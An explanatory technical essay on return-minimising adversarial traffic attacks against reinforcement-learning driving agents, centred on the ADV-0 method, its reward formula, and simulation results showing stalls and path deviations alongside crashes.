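# Attacks that lower a driving agent's return and cause stalls and path deviations instead of crashes

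## What a return-minimising attack on a driving agent is

A self-driving car is halfway across an intersection when another car turns across its path. The self-driving car brakes to a stop and stays there, even after the other car has driven on and the way ahead is clear. There has been no collision, but the trip has failed, and the car is now an obstacle in the middle of the intersection.

A return-minimising attack searches for movements of another road user that give a driving agent the lowest possible score, whether or not the two collide. The agent has been trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results and adjusts itself to score higher. In *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, Nie, Tang and colleagues (2026) built such an attacker into ADV-0, a training method in which simulated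 traffic learns to lower a driving agent's score while the agent learns to withstand it. They list stalls at intersections and departures from the planned path among the failures the attacker causes, and note that attacks aimed at crashes often leave these failures out.

### The ego and its score

The car under attack is called the ego vehicle, or ego. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into driving actions. In the main experiments of Nie and colleagues, the policy receives a list of numbers: the ego's speed, steering and heading, the distance and direction to reference points on its route, and the readings of a simulated lidar (a laser range-finder) with 30 beams and a 50-metre range. It outputs steering, throttle and brake commands. Some driving agents instead output a short planned path, which a conventional controller follows.

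The reward is the score for a single time step. Engineers usually write it by hand. It pays for progress and charges for safety violations, and some versions also charge for an uncomfortable ride. The rewards of a whole run, or episode, add up to the return. In the usual notation, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also use, the return is

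$$G=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, shrinks the rewards that come later. The effect can be large. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten steps a second, a reward that arrives nine seconds into the run counts for about 40 per cent of what it would have counted at the start.

Progress is how far the ego has advanced along the simulator's reference path, the line along the road that the ego should follow. Swerving to the side or standing still does not by itself add progress.

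These attacks take place in closed-loop simulation, where each action of the ego changes the situation it faces next. Open-loop testing compares the policy's output with a recording and then moves on to the next recorded moment whatever the output was, so a stall cannot develop. Nie and colleagues ran their experiments in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, on scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded city traffic. Each scene lasts nine seconds, so a car that "never" gets going again has probably stood still for a few seconds, and scenes this short cannot show whether it would have recovered after half a minute.

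### A game with opposite stakes

The attack has a compact mathematical form. It is one half of a two-player game:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\psi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the ego's policy, $\psi$ is the attacker's behaviour, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over scenes and chance. The inner minimum is the attack, which looks for the behaviour that gives a fixed ego policy the lowest expected return. The outer maximum is the defence, which looks for the policy with the highest expected return under the worst attack against it. The game is zero-sum because the attacker's reward is the ego's reward with the sign reversed.

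In this formula, a crash matters only to the extent that it lowers the return, so anything else that lowers the return by the same amount helps the attacker just as much. The form of the attacks therefore depends heavily on how the engineers wrote the reward.

The game also needs a limit on the attacker. Without one, the attacker could park a lorry across every lane and reduce any ego's progress to zero, but we would learn nothing from it. Nie and colleagues add a penalty that grows as the attacker's driving departs from a traffic prior, a model of recorded driving that estimates how likely a given movement of another vehicle is. The attacker then looks for movements that lower the ego's return and that a real driver might plausibly make.

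Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that vehicles are not fully competitive and that driving can break the zero-sum assumption. This is surely true of drivers, since most people want to get home and an encounter that delays both cars is bad for both. The zero-sum game is still useful as a way of searching for the worst plausible encounter, which a tired or careless driver may produce without wanting anything from the ego. The objection has more force against claims about how often such encounters happen, because the game provides no information about their frequency.

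Before the idea was used in traffic, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) proposed it for simulated robots in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. A policy trained in a simulator tends to fail in the real world, where friction and mass are a little different, and they treated such differences as extra forces acting on the robot. A second learning agent, the adversary, chose the forces. It could push the centre of a pendulum balanced on a cart, the foot of a one-legged hopper or both feet of a two-legged walker, and its reward was the negative of the robot's. The two trained in turns, starting with the robot, and each learned for some rounds while the other's policy was frozen. Pinto and colleagues limited the size of the forces, warning that an unreasonably strong adversary can always keep the robot from its task.

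Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, applied the scheme to vehicle control and met a related difficulty. In a zero-sum game, the adversary's best output is almost always a full-strength disturbance, since that disrupts the system most. They gave the adversary a partly cooperative reward so that its disturbances would be weaker while the vehicle was still learning and stronger as the vehicle improved. The traffic prior in ADV-0 serves part of the same purpose by limiting the attacker to plausible driving, but it does not adjust to the ego's skill.

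*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) is arguably a closer ancestor of the traffic attack, though it uses no disturbance forces. It tested whether an attacker could defeat a trained agent just by behaving in a certain way in view of that agent, using zero-sum games between simulated humanoid robots. The attacking robot controlled only its own body, yet it reliably beat strong opponents with movements that looked random and uncoordinated. The opponents had trained by playing against copies of themselves, which should have prepared them for a capable rival but evidently did not prepare them for such strange behaviour. Research on the original game also continues, and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still defines the adversary's reward as the negative of the protagonist's.

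### What the attacker controls

In the driving version, the attacker controls the trajectory of another road user. Nie and colleagues select a vehicle that the dataset marks as an object of interest in each recorded scene and replace its recorded movement with an adversarial one. When they test an ego, they fix this trajectory before the run begins, so only the ego can react to the other vehicle. This makes their attacker weaker than the adversary of Pinto and colleagues, which could choose a new force at every time step. Nie's attacker cannot wait for the ego to creep forward and then block it again. If the ego remains stopped long after the other car has passed, the attacker is no longer keeping it there, unless the planned path happens to end in the ego's way.

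The attacker cannot alter the ego's sensors, software or reward signal. Wu and colleagues sort attacks on reinforcement-learning agents by target: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions or the policy. Hostile traffic is an attack on the environment. The ego detects the other car correctly, its brakes and steering work normally, and it receives the true reward. Attacks that feed the car false sensor readings or tamper with its controls can also bring it to a halt, but they target its observations or actions instead.

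The ADV-0 attacker decides which trajectory will hurt the ego most by using records of how the ego drove in the same scene before and a scoring formula modelled on the ego's own reward. A company testing its own car has access to both, but a malicious stranger in the next lane would not. It therefore seems best to read "attacker" more as the name of a testing and training tool than as a forecast of what criminals might do on the road. Nie and colleagues note that their evaluation takes place in simulation and involves no adversarial driving on real roads.

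Reward poisoning is a different attack, but it is easily confused with this one because both concern the agent's reward. In reward poisoning, the attacker falsifies the reward itself while the agent is learning. In the setup of *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026), the attacker sees the situation, the action and the true reward $r$ after each action, and passes a different number $\hat r$ to the learner to make it follow a target policy. The paper measures the attack by the total falsification over training, $\sum |r-\hat r|$. For a class of simplified problems, it proves that some can be poisoned with a total that becomes negligible relative to the length of training, while others need a total that grows in proportion to that length.

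A poisoner might inflate a driving agent's reward for stopping at intersections until the agent learned to stop there even in ordinary traffic with no attacker present. A return-minimising attacker leaves the rewards unaltered and changes the situation in which the ego earns them. Once the hostile car is gone, the same policy drives as it did before. Training against such an attacker does change the policy, which is the purpose of ADV-0, but the ego still learns from accurate rewards in difficult situations. A poisoner also aims to produce one particular behaviour, while a return-minimising attacker aims for any behaviour that scores badly.

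### Failures without a crash

A non-collision failure is a run that goes badly even though the ego vehicle hits nothing. The discussion of ADV-0 gives stalls, path deviations and discomfort as examples.

In a stall, the ego vehicle stops or barely moves for longer than the situation requires. Stopping is often correct, so a car waiting for a pedestrian to cross begins to stall only if it still does not move once the pedestrian has reached the pavement and the road is free. Stalls are harder to count than crashes, partly because deciding when a stall begins takes some judgement about what a competent driver would have done.

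In a path deviation, the ego leaves its reference path. This is milder than driving off the road, since the ego may still be in the next lane or astride a lane marking. Nie and colleagues show a case in which the attacker cuts into the path of an ego that is going straight. The ego leaves the centre of its lane to avoid a crash, then stops making progress, and its accumulated reward stops growing. Swerving was presumably the right response, and the failure was the loss of progress that followed. The case shows how easily a deviation can lead to such a loss.

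Discomfort covers harsh braking, hard acceleration and jerky control. Engineers measure it through acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Nie and colleagues, for example, class a recorded scene as having "hard dynamics" when it contains braking harder than 4 metres per second squared or jerk above 4 metres per second cubed. Causing discomfort helps a return-minimising attacker only if the reward penalises it. Nie and colleagues mention discomfort penalties as a source of lost reward, but the reward formula for their main experiments has no comfort term, so discomfort does not directly lower the ego's return there.

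Most work on dangerous traffic scenarios uses a collision-only attacker, which chooses the behaviour most likely to make the ego crash. Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR*, define the field's objective as finding the scenario $S$ that maximises the probability of a collision, $P(E_{\text{col}}\mid S)$. From the attacking vehicle's 20 most likely next movements, their method picks the one that brings it closest to the ego while leaving the ego, by their estimate, able to avoid a crash. This condition excludes scenarios in which a crash is unavoidable, but the aim is still a collision. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, turn recorded traffic into dangerous traffic by resampling the movements of other vehicles, and *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) describes their method as choosing collision-prone trajectories. That paper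 measures the share of scenes that can yield a collision, the collision rate and the variety of impact points, so an ego that stops in a junction and stays there would not raise any of its scores.

Some studies measure an attack by the return the ego loses but train the adversary to cause collisions. Srinivasan and colleagues report their adversary's success as a fall in the ego's cumulative reward, but they reward the adversary with 1 point when only the ego crashes, half a point when both vehicles crash, minus 1 when only the adversary crashes, and 0 otherwise. The ego's return falls as a by-product of the collisions the adversary learned to cause.

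An attacker that minimises return can choose a different trajectory from one that only seeks collisions. Suppose the ego normally earns a return of 50 and the attacker has two trajectories to choose from. With trajectory A, the ego crashes in 30 per cent of runs and ends with 35, and otherwise earns 50, so its expected return is 45.5. With trajectory B, it never crashes but stalls halfway and ends with 25. A collision-only attacker chooses A because B never causes a crash, while a return-minimising attacker chooses B because it gives the lower expected return. In many scenes both would choose the same trajectory, since a crash ends the run and prevents further progress. Their choices differ most when the ego is good at avoiding collisions but poor at resuming its trip.

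## How a driving reward scores a stall, a detour and a crash

Whether an attacker does better by stalling the ego or by crashing it is a matter of arithmetic, and the numbers come from the reward that the engineers wrote. In ADV-0, Nie and colleagues give the ego this score at each time step:

$$R_t=(d_t-d_{t-1})+0.1\,v_t+R_{\text{success}}-P_{\text{collision}}-P_{\text{offroad}}$$

The first term gives the ego one point for each metre it advances along the reference path, where $d_t$ is its position on that path. The second term rewards speed, $v_t$. The other three terms are zero at almost every step. $R_{\text{success}}$ adds 10 points when the ego reaches its destination, $P_{\text{collision}}$ subtracts 10 when it hits a vehicle or an object, and $P_{\text{offroad}}$ subtracts 10 when it drives over the edge of the drivable road. Any of these events also ends the run.

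A crash takes 10 points from the ego and ends the run, so the ego also loses the progress reward and arrival bonus it would have earned on the rest of the trip. That lost reward can exceed the 10-point penalty. A stalled ego loses the same future reward but avoids the penalty. The formula has no penalty for standing still or taking a long time.

Two of the six learning algorithms that Nie and colleagues test also use a signal called a cost, which is 1 when a safety violation occurs and 0 otherwise. These algorithms try to keep the total cost below a set limit. A stall has a cost of zero, even if the car stops in the middle of a junction and stays there.

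### The unit of speed

Nie and colleagues do not state the unit of $v_t$, which affects what the formula rewards. The simulator runs at ten steps a second, so a car moving at $v$ metres per second covers $0.1v$ metres in one step. If $v_t$ is in metres per second, the speed term equals this distance. Its sum is then the total distance driven, and the formula in effect rewards the ego twice for every metre.

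The simulator's own reward suggests that the speed term is much smaller. The simulator, described in *MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021), can build scenes from computer-generated roads or import them from recorded traffic, and each kind of scene has its own default reward. According to the documentation page *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, the default for generated roads divides the car's speed by a maximum of 80 km/h and multiplies the result by 0.1, so the speed term never exceeds 0.1 points a step. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025), which trains driving agents in the same simulator, uses the same scaling. At 36 km/h, the car receives 1 point a step for progress along the path and 0.045 for speed. Both amounts rise in proportion to speed, so the speed term always adds about 4.5 per cent to the progress reward.

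The ADV-0 reward has the same form as this default, but its penalties are 10 instead of 5. Nie and colleagues therefore probably used the scaled speed and left the scaling out of their formula. Their attacker relies on a quick estimate of the return that has no speed term. This omission is minor if the term is small, but serious if the term doubles the reward for moving.

### A 60-metre route

This example uses a 60-metre route and an undiscounted return that counts only progress and the terms that apply at the end of a run. It assumes the ego vehicle has arrived once it has covered 95 per cent of the route, as in the attacker's quick estimate.

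| What the ego does | Progress | End of run | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives, at 57 m | 57 | +10 | 67 |
| Crashes at 45 m | 45 | −10 | 35 |
| Stalls at 20 m | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Crashes at 20 m | 20 | −10 | 10 |
| Never moves | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A crash scores 10 points less than a stall at the same spot. The ego also gains 10 points for every 10 metres it drives, which takes one second at 36 km/h, so a stall scores lower than any crash more than 10 metres further on. The stall at 20 metres scores 20 points, while the crash at 45 metres scores 35. To get the lowest return, an attacker should stop the ego as early as it can, and doing so with a collision lowers the return by only another 10 points.

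The speed term strengthens this preference. If it doubles the reward for each metre, 5 metres of driving offset the crash penalty, so an early stall gives a lower return than even more of the possible crashes. With MetaDrive's scaling, the distance is about 9.6 metres. Discounting has little effect here. For a car at a steady 36 km/h and $\gamma=0.99$, it lowers the break-even distance from 10 metres to about 9.5.

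An attacker also has to consider how likely each outcome is. Suppose that one trajectory is certain to stall the ego at 20 metres, while another makes it crash at the same spot with probability $q$ and otherwise lets it arrive. The second trajectory has an expected return of $10q+67(1-q)$, which is below the stall's return of 20 only if $q$ is greater than about 82 per cent. If the crash is less likely than that, the certain stall lowers the expected return more.

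The length of a stall affects the return only through the distance the ego loses. At 36 km/h, the ego needs 5.7 seconds to cover 57 metres, and the recorded scenes last nine seconds. If we ignore the time it takes to brake and pull away, a two-second pause doesn't lower the return, because the ego still arrives before the scene ends. A five-second pause leaves time for only 40 metres, so the return drops from 67 to 40. On a longer recording, the same five-second pause might not lower the return.

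### Crashing compared with staying parked

Most people would rather have a car stop needlessly after 20 metres than crash after 45, yet the crash scores 15 points more. This kind of reversal is common in research on driving agents. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that apply reinforcement learning to driving and drew up eight checks for their rewards. Failing any of the first four means that the reward is faulty:

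- it pays for a driving habit instead of an outcome, without a safeguard;
- it ranks two trips in the opposite order from the one people agree on;
- it tolerates more risk than people would;
- it contains a loophole that the agent can learn to exploit.

Failing one of the other four checks is a warning. The reward may leave out an outcome that matters or count one twice, its designers may have tuned it by trial and error, or their paper may describe the problem incompletely.

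Knox and colleagues checked the ranking by comparing a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. The crash scored higher under seven of the nine rewards they had enough detail to check. The ADV-0 reward gives the same result on the 60-metre route, where a crash at 30 metres scores 20 points and a parked car scores none.

The check on risk applies to rewards that rank the two trips correctly as well. It uses an idea from utility theory, the study of how to score uncertain outcomes consistently. Let $G$ be the return of a whole trip. If a crash is worse than staying parked, and staying parked is worse than arriving, there is some probability of success $p$ at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

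$$G(\text{parked})=p\,G(\text{arrive})+(1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

With any lower chance of success, the car should decline to drive. Knox and colleagues turn this indifference point into a distance:

$$\text{km per crash}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}+0.5\right)\times\text{length of the route in km}$$

The fraction is the number of successful trips per failed trip, and the 0.5 accounts for the half of the route that the failed trip covers before the crash. A large result means the reward requires safe driving.

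Under even the strictest of the nine rewards, a car would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk Americans aged 16 or 17 do. Their estimate is rough, since they took the rate of police-reported crashes for that age group and multiplied the risk by 37 to allow for alcohol, but it would have to be off by a factor of 2,000 for even the strictest reward to require driving as safe as that of these teenagers. One of the nine rewards came from work on a racing game, and Knox and colleagues say that road standards should not apply to it.

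On the 60-metre route, the ADV-0 reward does not have an indifference point for a crash halfway. Staying parked earns 0, arriving earns 67 and crashing at 30 metres earns 20, so the equation becomes

$$0=67p+20(1-p)$$

and its solution, $p=-20/47$, is not a probability. An ego that crashed halfway on every single trip would still score better than one that never set off. An indifference point exists only for crashes in the first 10 metres. With a crash at 5 metres, which scores −5, it is at $p=5/72$, or about 7 per cent. An ego that crashed on 93 trips out of 100 would then do about as well as a parked car.

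Staying parked may not be a realistic alternative in scenes that begin with the ego vehicle already in traffic. Knox and colleagues also discuss an argument for keeping the penalty small. An agent that still drives badly may respond to a heavy penalty by learning not to move, and then it never gets the practice it needs. They answer that engineers can start from a better policy, or begin with a light penalty and raise it to its proper level as the agent improves.

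A realistic crash penalty would also change what the attacker looks for. Suppose the engineers wanted the 60-metre reward to break even at one crash per 1,000 kilometres, or about 16,700 successful trips per crash. The formula would then require a crash penalty of about 1.1 million points. The attacker would gain more from a one-in-20,000 chance of a crash halfway than from a guaranteed stall at 20 metres, so in almost every situation it would behave like an attacker that seeks only collisions.

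The preference for early stalls in ADV-0 thus depends on a crash penalty that is very low by human standards. The stalls are still real, and a low penalty may be sensible for a tool meant to find them. But the return does not measure how harmful each outcome would be on a road. The attacker's preference for a stall over a crash reflects how the engineers weighted progress against collisions.

### Leaving the path

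A detour lowers the ego's reward only slightly, because moving sideways doesn't change the score. If the ego drives 20 metres while shifting 3 metres to the side, it still advances 19.8 metres and earns only 0.2 points less than it would by driving straight. It could drive the rest of the route in the neighbouring lane and receive almost the same reward for progress.

A deviation lowers the return substantially when the ego stops advancing, as in the cut-in case described earlier. Missing a turn should have a similar effect, because driving down the wrong street doesn't advance the ego along its route. The penalty jumps when the ego leaves the drivable road, since it loses 10 points and the run ends. The attacker therefore gains from pushing the ego off its path only if this also holds the ego up or forces it off the road.

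MetaDrive's default reward for recorded scenes treats deviations differently. It has no speed term, and at every step it subtracts a penalty for the ego's distance from the recorded trajectory, up to half a point at 4 metres. Beyond 4 metres, the run ends with a penalty of 5. An ego that drives 2 metres to the side for three seconds loses 7.5 points, while the penalty for hitting another vehicle is only 1. If Nie and colleagues had kept this default, their attacker could have lowered the ego's return by pushing it sideways, even when it kept moving.

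The default reward for generated roads has another penalty for leaving the path. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* explains that the reward for progress and speed changes sign when the car drives the wrong way, so moving forward loses points. The ADV-0 formula has no such factor, so it doesn't penalize a swerve into the oncoming lane itself as long as the ego stays on the road and avoids a collision.

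There is a good reason to leave out a penalty for sideways movement. Knox and colleagues found that at least 13 of the 19 papers reward driving habits, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes, as well as outcomes. They point out that a penalty for changing lanes would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable driver or pedestrian. This problem would be acute in adversarial traffic, where swerving is often the right response. If every sideways movement were penalized, the ego's return would fall when it swerved to avoid a crash, and the lower return would count as a success for the attacker.

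### Comfort

The main ADV-0 reward has no comfort term, so two egos that stop at the same spot receive the same progress reward, even if one brakes gently and the other brakes hard. Hard braking can reduce the return only by shortening the distance the ego travels.

Discomfort penalties do appear in another formula. Nie and colleagues also apply ADV-0 to two path planners, PlanTF and SMART. To fine-tune them, they score each planned path over the next two seconds:

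| What the score covers | Weight |
|---|---|
| Progress | 1 |
| Collision | 20 |
| Leaving the lane or road | 5 |
| Difference from a speed of 10 m/s | 0.2 |
| Acceleration | 0.1 |
| Jerk | 0.1 |

Comfort makes up a small part of this score. Before fine-tuning, PlanTF's chosen paths earned an average of 14.17 points for progress and lost 0.34 for discomfort, about 2 per cent as much. The speed item directly penalizes standing still, which the main reward does not. But this score trains the planner, while the attacker still uses an estimate based on the main reward, so it has no incentive to cause a rough ride even against these planners.

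Knox and colleagues use almost the same case to illustrate an attribute missing from a reward. If the reward increases with progress but leaves out the passengers' experience, the trained car may accelerate and brake sharply because it isn't penalized for doing so.

The documentation of highway-env, a simple driving simulator, makes a reasonable case for rewarding only fast progress and the absence of collisions. Good driving should then emerge from learning. For example, an agent learns to keep a safe distance from the car in front without being rewarded for it, because that car might brake at any time.

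The argument works for behaviour that protects something the reward already covers. Keeping a safe gap prevents collisions, so an agent that loses points for collisions has a reason to do it. Gentle braking has no comparable link to speed or collisions, and an agent could brake harshly at every junction without losing points. I would not expect an agent trained on such a reward to learn to drive comfortably, except by accident.

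### The same attack on other rewards

An attacker that minimises the return can expose only failures that lower it, and recent driving rewards vary considerably in what they penalise.

In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025) trained a car in the CARLA driving simulator to adjust its style to its user. One part of the reward is the same for every user. It subtracts 3.5 points for unnecessary idling and a third of a point for each unit of sideways distance from the route, and it penalises abrupt steering and throttle. A second part depends on how much the user cares about comfort, speed, efficiency and an aggressive style. The comfort score falls with jerk and with sudden changes in speed, acceleration or control. A run ends if the car makes no progress for 200 steps (20 seconds) or strays more than 6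 metres from its route.

These weights would make a stall very attractive to an attacker. The basic penalty for a collision is 5 points, multiplied by up to 1.7 depending on what the car hits, plus an amount that depends on the acceleration at impact. Ending the run deducts another 5, so the car loses at most 13.5 points in a collision with negligible acceleration. If the idling penalty applies at every step, as the formula suggests, the car loses 14 points in 0.4 seconds of unnecessary waiting.

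The comfort score offsets part of the idling penalty. It starts at 1.2 points per step and subtracts for rough driving, so a stationary car receives the full amount. Even for a user who cares only about comfort, this offsets about a third of the penalty. Surmann and colleagues did not run an attack, but their formula suggests that a heavy idling penalty, meant to discourage stalls, also gives a return-minimising attacker more reason to cause them. This may be useful for training, since the ego would meet more of the situations in which it tends to stall.

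Emerge Lab's simulator documentation describes a much sparser reward. The ego gets +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for colliding or leaving the road, and one version adds a very small penalty for jerk. The documentation lists no reward for progress, so an ego that stalls scores about 0 wherever it stops, and one that crashes scores about −1. An early stall can therefore never score below a late crash, whereas in many cases it does under the ADV-0 reward.

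The table below shows how each reward penalizes the main kinds of failure. Each reward uses its own point scale, so the raw numbers are comparable only within a reward.

| Reward | Standing still | Leaving the path | Harsh control | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, main reward | Lost progress and arrival bonus | Nothing until the road edge, then 10 | Nothing | 10 |
| MetaDrive, recorded scenes | Lost progress and arrival bonus | Up to 0.5 a step, then 5 beyond 4 m | Sharp steering at speed | 1 |
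| Surmann and colleagues | 3.5 when idling unnecessarily, plus lost progress | A third of a point per unit of distance; run ends beyond 6 m | Abrupt control; jerk, if the user values comfort | At least 5, plus 5 for ending the run |
| Emerge Lab | Lost goal bonus | Nothing until off the road, then 1 | Very small charge for jerk in one version | 1 |

Even though the sparse reward gives nothing for progress, a return-minimising attacker may still prefer to cause a stall, because a stalled car misses the reward for arriving. Suppose again that one trajectory is certain to stall the ego, while another causes a crash with probability $q$ and otherwise lets the ego reach its goal. The second trajectory has an expected return of $1-2q$, so the attacker prefers the certain stall unless the chance of a crash is above 50 per cent. Under the ADV-0 reward, with the stall and the crash both at 20 metres,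 the threshold was 82 per cent.

These differences make it hard to interpret an attack without the exact reward. Knox and colleagues examined ten of their 19 papers in detail and found that only one fully described the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a run. They had to ask the other authors for the missing information. Nie and colleagues report all four, except for the unit of speed, so readers can work out why a given stall scored worse than a given crash.

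## What failures the attack produced in simulation

Most of the evidence that a return-minimising attacker finds failures other than crashes comes from one small experiment. Nie and colleagues compared four ways of choosing a hostile trajectory and counted how often the ego crashed and how often it failed without crashing. Their larger comparison of ADV-0 with other attackers reports only collisions and returns, so it gives only indirect evidence about stalls and path deviations.

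### Three egos and one attacking car

The larger comparison runs in MetaDrive on nine-second Waymo scenes in which vehicles interact closely. In each scene, the ego first drives through the recorded traffic. The attacker's traffic model takes the ego's path as input and generates 32 candidate trajectories for one other vehicle. The attacker picks the candidate with the lowest proxy score, a quick geometric estimate of the ego's return. The scene then restarts with the other vehicle following that trajectory.

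The attack targets three kinds of ego. A replay ego repeats the recorded car's movements. A rule-based ego uses the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that sets a car's speed from the gap to the vehicle ahead. The trained agent was trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, in recorded traffic with no attacker present. Because the replay ego cannot respond to anything, only the other two can react to the attack by stalling or leaving their path.

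### Two pictured attacks

Nie and colleagues illustrate the attack with pictures of single scenes and the ego's accumulated reward. In one scene, the cut-in described earlier forces the ego off the centre of its lane. The ego's accumulated reward levels off but does not fall, as the reward formula predicts. Nie and colleagues describe a "drastic drop in accumulated reward" in such cases, but the reward drops only in comparison with what the ego would have earned on a clear road.

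The example beside it is a collision near the end of the scene, where the crash penalty sharply lowers the accumulated reward. By then the ego vehicle has already collected most of its reward for progress, so an early stall would usually have reduced its total reward more.

These pictures show that the attack can make the ego vehicle stray from its path or stall without crashing. They are hand-picked, though, and don't show how often this happens.

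### Four ways of choosing a trajectory

The small experiment does provide rates. Nie and colleagues trained the ego and the attacker's traffic model together in five runs that differed only in random seed, and tested the pair after 250,000, 500,000, 750,000 and one million steps. At each point in each run, the traffic model proposed 32 candidates for each of 20 scenes held out from training, and the simulator ran every candidate against the ego, for a total of 12,800 simulations.

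Knowing all the outcomes made it possible to compare the candidates that different rules would choose. Each rule made 400 choices, one for each combination of 20 scenes, five seeds and four points in training. The table shows the results, with the standard deviation over the five seeds.

| How the rule chooses | Crashes | Non-collision failures | Ego's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the traffic model | 31% ± 4 | 7% ± 1 | 43.2 ± 1.4 |
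| By collision only | 57% ± 3 | 8% ± 6 | 34.6 ± 1.8 |
| By proxy score | 51% ± 3 | 21% ± 2 | 29.9 ± 1.7 |
| By simulated return | 54% ± 2 | 23% ± 3 | 27.6 ± 1.6 |

Compared with random traffic, choosing by collision nearly doubles the ego's crash rate but hardly changes its rate of non-collision failures, so aiming for crashes evidently does not produce more of these other failures. Choosing by proxy score instead lowers the crash rate by 6 percentage points, raises the rate of non-collision failures by 13 percentage points, and reduces the ego's score by a further 4.7 points.

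The non-collision failures follow from the attack's objective rather than from errors in the proxy score, such as overrating trajectories that only seem to block the ego. The last row of the table shows the results of choosing candidates by simulated return, which is measured by running each one. This yields slightly more non-collision failures than choosing by the proxy, so an attacker with perfect knowledge of the outcomes would still cause them.

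Crashes are still the most common failure under every rule. With the proxy score, they outnumber non-collision failures by more than two to one. Compared with random traffic, the proxy raises the crash rate by 20 percentage points and the rate of non-collision failures by 14 points. The attack causes stalls and deviations in addition to crashes, and it causes them instead of crashes only in comparison with a collision-only attacker.

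### How much each failure cost the ego

The average returns allow a rough estimate of what each kind of outcome was worth. Let $C$ be the average return of a run that ends in a crash, $N$ that of a non-collision failure and $S$ that of all other runs. If these averages are the same whichever rule chose the trajectory, and no run counts as both kinds of failure, the first three rows of the table give three equations:

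$$\begin{aligned}43.2&=0.31\,C+0.07\,N+0.62\,S\\34.6&=0.57\,C+0.08\,N+0.35\,S\\29.9&=0.51\,C+0.21\,N+0.28\,S\end{aligned}$$

The solution is a return of about 25 points for a crash, 6 for a non-collision failure and 56 for any other run. With these values, the expected return for the fourth rule is 28.0, close to the measured 27.6.

The value of $N$ is uncertain, since a change of one point in a single measured return can shift it by about 7. The order of the outcomes is more reliable than the exact numbers, and it fits how the reward is calculated. An ego that crashes after 35 metres ends with about 25 points, while one that stalls after 6 metres ends with 6. The non-collision failures in this experiment therefore seem to have happened early in the route, where they lowered the ego's return more than a typical crash.

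An ego that drives 16 metres and then leaves the road, losing 10 points, also gets a return of 6, so we cannot tell from the returns whether an ego stalled or left the road.

### The twenty scenes

The 400 choices per rule all come from the same 20 scenes, so they are weaker evidence than 400 independent choices would be. A single junction where the ego stalls every time adds 5 percentage points to the rate, and the difference between the proxy score and the collision-only rule is smaller than the effect of three such scenes. The standard deviations in the table measure only how much the rates vary between training runs on these 20 scenes. The rates on 20 other scenes might be quite different.

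The collision-only rule's results also vary a lot between seeds. Its rate of non-collision failures has a mean of 8 per cent and a standard deviation of 6, so it must have caused hardly any in some training runs and a fair number in others. I still expect the gap between this rule and the proxy score to survive a larger test, because it is about twice that deviation and also appears with the simulated return, but I am much less certain of its size.

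The rates also combine egos of very different skill, from four points in training that Nie and colleagues do not report separately. The earliest had completed only a quarter of its training, and a partly trained ego may well freeze in situations that it later learns to handle. Even the randomly chosen trajectories led to crashes in 31 per cent of runs, while the trained agent in the larger comparison crashed in 17 per cent of runs in recorded traffic. Either the early egos drove badly, or the traffic model had already learned to propose hostile movements, or both.

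### Comparison with other attackers

The larger comparison covers ADV-0 and seven other attackers. The most informative of the seven are CAT, which searches for collisions, and a hand-written rule that sends the other car into the ego car's path.

| Attacker | Rule-based ego: collisions | Rule-based ego: return | Trained agent: collisions | Trained agent: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (recorded traffic) | 19.0% | 51.8 | 16.8% | 51.7 |
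| CAT | 43.1% | 43.5 | 36.8% | 42.3 |
| ADV-0 | 45.8% | 40.0 | 40.7% | 39.1 |
| Hand-written interception | 74.7% | 32.1 | 69.6% | 24.9 |

ADV-0 causes more collisions than CAT and leaves both egos with a lower return. It also outperforms the five attackers not shown in the table, which leave the trained agent with returns between 42.0 and 51.8. The weakest of these does not lower the return.

The hand-written rule reduces the trained agent's return by 27 points, more than twice the reduction from ADV-0. Nie and colleagues write that ADV-0 "consistently outperforms competing baselines", which is true only if we leave this rule out. They leave it out because they treat it as an oracle that represents the worst physically possible attack. The rule draws a smooth curve from the other car to the ego's path, producing an aggressive cut-in or sudden braking. Unlike ADV-0, it does not have to choose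 among movements that are plausible under a traffic model.

ADV-0 lowers the agent's return more than the other learned or optimised attackers in the comparison, but a simple rule without a traffic prior lowers it much further. It is fair to class the rule separately, since an attacker with no limits on how it drives should win, but this means ADV-0 leads only among the learned or optimised attackers.

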